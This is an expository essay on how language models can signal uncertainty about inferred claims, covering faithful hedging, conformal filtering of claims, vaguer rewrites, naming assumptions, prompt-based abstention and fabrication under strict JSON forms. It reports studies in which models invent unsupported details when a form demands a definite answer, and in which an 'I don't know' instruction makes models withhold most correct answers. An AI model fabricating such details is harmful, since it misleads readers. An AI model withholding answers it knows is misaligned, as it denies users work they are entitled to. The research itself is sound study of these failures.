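The *decisiveness* of an assertion A, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would assign to A from the wording alone. A language model estimates this probability. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between dec(A) and conf(A) over all its assertions.

Suppose a model answers ten times whether Dana attended, saying yes nine times and no once. Its confidence that she attended is 0.9. If readers take "Dana attended" as certain, that answer has a faithfulness of 0.9, while "Dana very probably attended" could score 1. If the model also answers ten times what she presented, naming the budget four times and something else six times, "Dana presented the budget" scores only 0.4.

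The formula suits models that always attempt an answer. If a model replied "The file doesn't say" nine times and "the budget" once, the formula would assign "the budget" a confidence of 1, because "The file doesn't say" doesn't contradict any answer.

Yona and colleagues consider faithful uncertainty more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model's output has to reflect only the model's own state, whether or not that state matches the world. Hedging also avoids the "utility tax" of abstention, because the model can give doubtful answers with a warning instead of withholding them.

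Training a model to state an inference with its uncertainty is hard. The hedges in example answers are fixed, so they can become wrong as the model's knowledge shifts during training. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears.

### Objections to hedging

If an assistant adds "probably" to every sentence, a reader can't tell which claims are less certain. Yona and colleagues therefore require the wording of each assertion to match the model's confidence in it. But their summary score is a poor test of this. It averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, and they report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 is supposed to mean that wording is unrelated to confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence averages one half. But a model that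 attached the same fifty-fifty hedge to everything would have an average gap of only a quarter, so it would score 0.75, higher than leading models typically do, even though its hedges carry no information. Users of the score should therefore also check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

Faithful wording does not prevent errors the model is sure of. If Dana's plane turned back and the model overlooks this every time, its confidence that she attended is 1, so a flat "Dana attended" is faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. Here the file already contains that knowledge, so a separate search for defeaters could catch the mistake.

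Readers may also misunderstand or ignore a hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that nobody knows exactly how much doubt "likely" expresses, and that even "an 80% chance" might describe the model's confidence rather than how often such answers are right. Yona and colleagues respond to a related complaint, that users prefer decisive answers, by noting that a hedge can apply to a single date or line of code without cluttering the rest. This makes hedges less annoying, but someone could still copy "Dana probably attended" into a report as "Dana attended".

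The most serious objection for default reasoning is that a model can give the same answer consistently without evidence for it. A model might have been trained on so many accounts of board meetings with budget presentations that it answers "the budget" ten times out of ten. Under the definition, it may then assert this without hedging, even though nothing in the file supports it. Yona and colleagues can reply that the wording still accurately reflects the model's state, which is all they require. But a reader of the file wants to know what the file supports, and for that an assistant still needs something like the claim test.

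### Deleting claims until an error target is met

A developer may want a guarantee about errors, which hedges don't provide. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, obtain one by deleting doubtful claims. They adapt *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses a sample of past cases to set a threshold for new ones:

1. Have the model answer *n* sample questions, split each answer into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
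2. Give every claim a confidence score. For each answer, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
3. Sort these *n* numbers from lowest to highest. Let α be the share of answers that may contain a false claim. The threshold is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In new answers, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

If new questions come from the same source as the sample, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most α.

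Suppose nine sample answers give the numbers 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The model then writes that Dana flew to Oslo (score 0.98), attended the meeting (0.85) and presented the budget (0.50).

| Answers that may contain an error | Position in the ranking | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 0.70 | Flight, attendance |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | Flight |
| 5% | 10 | None, as there are only nine numbers | None |

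With a target of 20%, the method does what a reader would want, but with a target of 10% it deletes the attendance claim because one sample answer, perhaps on a different subject, contained a false claim that scored 0.90. A target of 5% requires at least 19 sample answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. On biographies, it kept around half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. That share rose by about 15 points on questions from web searches, where the method deleted about a quarter of the claims, and by about the same amount on mathematics, where it deleted about a tenth. They warned that the threshold could be so high that the output is uninformative or empty.

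Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the method can return empty answers at strict targets. They gave models reference texts that contained or implied the answer, so an empty answer was a failure. The usual measure counts it as a success because it contains no false claims. The guarantee also failed when the sample differed from the questions in use. When GPT-4 wrote the sample claims and a smaller model wrote the test answers, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Planting plausible falsehoods in the test answers had a similar effect. When the researchers planted them in the sample too, the method could meet its target again but returned far more empty answers.

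Chen and colleagues report that small models trained to judge entailment matched or outperformed much larger language models as scorers, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Whether such a scorer keeps a default conclusion like "Dana attended" depends on the standard of entailment its annotators used.

Filtering out claims can also leave an answer that makes no sense, for instance if it removes the claim about Dana's flight but keeps "She met the chair there." *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that samples whole answers with high scores instead of filtering out claims afterwards. This method gives more useful results than filtering, especially where claims depend heavily on one another.

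### Making a claim less specific

Part of a doubtful claim may be worth keeping. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a 2023 demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without the words "very first".

In one method, a model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each one. For each claim rated below a threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, rates those too, and keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold. If none does, it drops the claim. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

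To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed a measure of how much information survives. They used the number of things of which a claim could be true. If E is the set of all people in the database Wikidata and E_c is the set of those who fit claim c, then

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Based on these counts, "born in London" has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" has 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the first would keep none.

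Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 other questions that call for long answers. They averaged the share of false claims over different amounts of retained information. For GPT-5.2's biographies, this average was 36% lower after making claims vaguer than after deleting them. Across the five models, it was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on the other questions. People and language-model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference varied by model.

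Jiang and colleagues base the vaguer version on 100 answers sampled from the model. They start a group with the most common answer, then add nearby answers, closest first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020 and the other answers are 2019 and 2016, they add 2019 first. A language model then writes a claim that covers the whole group. They use a sample of questions with known answers to determine how large the group must be to meet an accuracy target.

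Some of the results are too vague to use. A model trained on these rewrites did not change the founding date of the United States at the confidence levels shown. At a moderate level, it reduced Miguel Díaz's birth date from 8 May 1994 to 1994, which is still helpful. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is not useful. In another example, the answer for Pepi Litman's birthplace changed from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which fits several cities.

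Making a claim vaguer works well when the doubt is about a detail, such as a date or a birthplace. But the doubt about Dana is whether she attended the meeting at all, and no vaguer version of "attended" covers both possibilities. "Dana had business in Oslo that week" is safer, but it doesn't answer the question.

Making a fabricated claim vaguer can raise its probability without giving it any support. "Dana presented something" is more likely to be true than "Dana presented the budget", but the file contains no more reason to believe it. The model has to weaken the claim to "Dana took part in the meeting" before a default supports it.

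### Naming the assumption

In the sentence "She presumably attended, unless the trip was cut short", the word "presumably" marks the claim as a default conclusion, and the "unless" clause names something that would defeat it. A percentage can't do either. The sentence roughly translates the rule attends(X) ← flew(X), not diverted(X) into English.

Naming an exception to an inference is more useful than giving a probability when the reader knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose a colleague has heard that Dana's plane turned back. If the assistant reports a 95% chance that she attended, the colleague can't tell whether it has already taken the plane into account. If the assistant says that she attended unless her trip was cut short, the colleague can see that it found no sign of a shortened trip, and can withdraw the conclusion without asking again.

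| Answer | What the reader learns | What a colleague who knows about the plane can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana attended." | The conclusion | Suspect an error, or assume she took a later flight |
| "There is a 95% chance that Dana attended." | The conclusion and its strength | Wonder whether the 95% already allows for the plane |
| "Dana had business in Oslo that week." | The purpose of the trip | Nothing, since attendance does not come up |
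| "She flew to Oslo for the meeting, so she presumably attended, unless the trip was cut short." | The conclusion, the evidence and an exception | Withdraw the conclusion |

Yona and colleagues say a single confidence number is insufficient. A model can be unsure because a question is ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge, and they want the wording to show which. A reader told "It depends on what you meant" can clarify the question, while one told "I do not recall" can look the answer up. Stating the assumption behind an inference similarly tells the reader what to check.

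An assistant can't name every exception to an inference, and a long list would make the answer hard to find. It should name one or two that are reasonably likely and that the reader could check. If the evidence itself might be misleading, the assistant can name an undercutting defeater, as in "assuming the travel office recorded the purpose correctly".

Stating an assumption can also disguise a fabrication. "Dana presented the budget, assuming she was the one presenting it" is true by definition and useless. "Assuming the usual agenda" suggests that the assistant knows of a usual agenda, even if it doesn't. The assistant should check that a default supports the claim before adding the assumption. A percentage is still helpful when the reader has to weigh a risk, and an answer can include both a percentage and an assumption.

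The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, bears on this choice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. By that standard, a model that has only inferred Dana's attendance should not present it as a recorded fact. When OpenAI described an earlier version, since replaced, it said it wanted its models to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details" as they worked to understand a user's goals.

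The updated Spec also covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This understanding often rests on defaults too. An assistant that books Dana's hotel for the only board meeting in the calendar can add that it assumed this was the right meeting.

### Asking for caution in the prompt

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds three things to a prompt: a request for a confidence score with each answer, a statement of the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as telling the truth and being responsible for the consequences of one's words. In the main version, a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. A model that maximised its expected score would answer only when it was more than 70% likely to be right.

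The researchers tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of questions, often about obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess to count the correct answers it had withheld. The table compares I-CALM with a plain prompt, an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, and a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to match I-CALM's coverage.

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Share of given answers that were wrong | Correct answers kept |
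|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain prompt | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" instruction | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence threshold | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain prompt | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence threshold | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 81% |

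The bare instruction did the most damage, making GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its correct answers and Llama nearly all of its. I-CALM avoided this, but a simple threshold did slightly better for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM was 28.7% better than the threshold at selecting which answers to withhold, averaged over three models. Most of that gain comes from Llama, the oldest of the three.

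Removing any one part made GPT-5 mini worse at choosing when to answer. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25% of the questions. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong.

The model did not use the points to calculate when to answer. In one variant, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points left the share of wrong answers at about 42%, although a model that maximised its score would have answered only when almost certain at the higher penalty. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model would have scored highest by never answering, but it still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it knew.

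One of the principles is "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A careful reading allows default conclusions and rules out fabrications, but a model might treat the principle as a ban on all assumptions and withhold default conclusions too. The experiments tested only short factual questions, so they cannot show which reading models follow. For work with documents, a prompt could ask the model to state any assumption it makes and the evidence for it.

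### Forms that leave no room for doubt

Such instructions fail if the required format has no place for a qualification. Many programs require a model to fill in a form, often in JSON, a text format that organises data into named fields. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what 13 models do when a form asks for something the input doesn't contain. One set of tasks asked how people had reacted to a social media post, but gave the models only the post and its counts of likes and replies, without the replies themselves. The table shows how often models made up a reaction when they could answer in prose, when every field of the form allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", and when the form required a definite answer.

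| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose but always invented one on the strict form. Haiku never invented one there, but it broke the format every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did the same in most cases. Software that expects JSON would treat those replies as failures.

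Usman told six models not to infer how people felt. This worked well in prose, but on the strict form it made no difference to four of them. In tests of five small open models, the software guaranteed that "insufficient evidence" was an available choice, but the models never chose it for the overall reaction.

In a second set of tasks, the input was a customer support ticket with no transcript of the phone call. On the strict form, GPT-5.5 chose a definite mood for the customer in all 20 cases, because that field was a closed list. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text, where the model could write that none was available. When the ticket included a transcript, all four proprietary models filled in every field correctly.

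Usman counts every definite mood as a fabrication, since the call is missing. But in one example, GPT-5.5 was given a high-priority ticket from someone who had already made contact three times, and it chose "frustrated". Customers in that position are normally frustrated, so "presumably frustrated, given three earlier contacts" would be a reasonable default conclusion. The closed list of moods made the model present this inference as an observation. Adding only an "insufficient evidence" option would lose the inference.

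A better form would separate the answer from its basis. For Dana, it could have these fields:

| Field | Allowed values | Entry for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | Yes, no, unknown | Yes |
| Basis | Stated, presumed, none | Presumed |
| Evidence | Free text | Flew to Oslo for the meeting |
| Exception | Free text, may be empty | Trip cut short |

A program can then put only "stated" entries on an official attendance list and still use "presumed" ones to decide whom to ask about the meeting. A developer should test whether a model uses "presumed" and "none" correctly before relying on either label, because several models did not use the opt-out that Usman offered.
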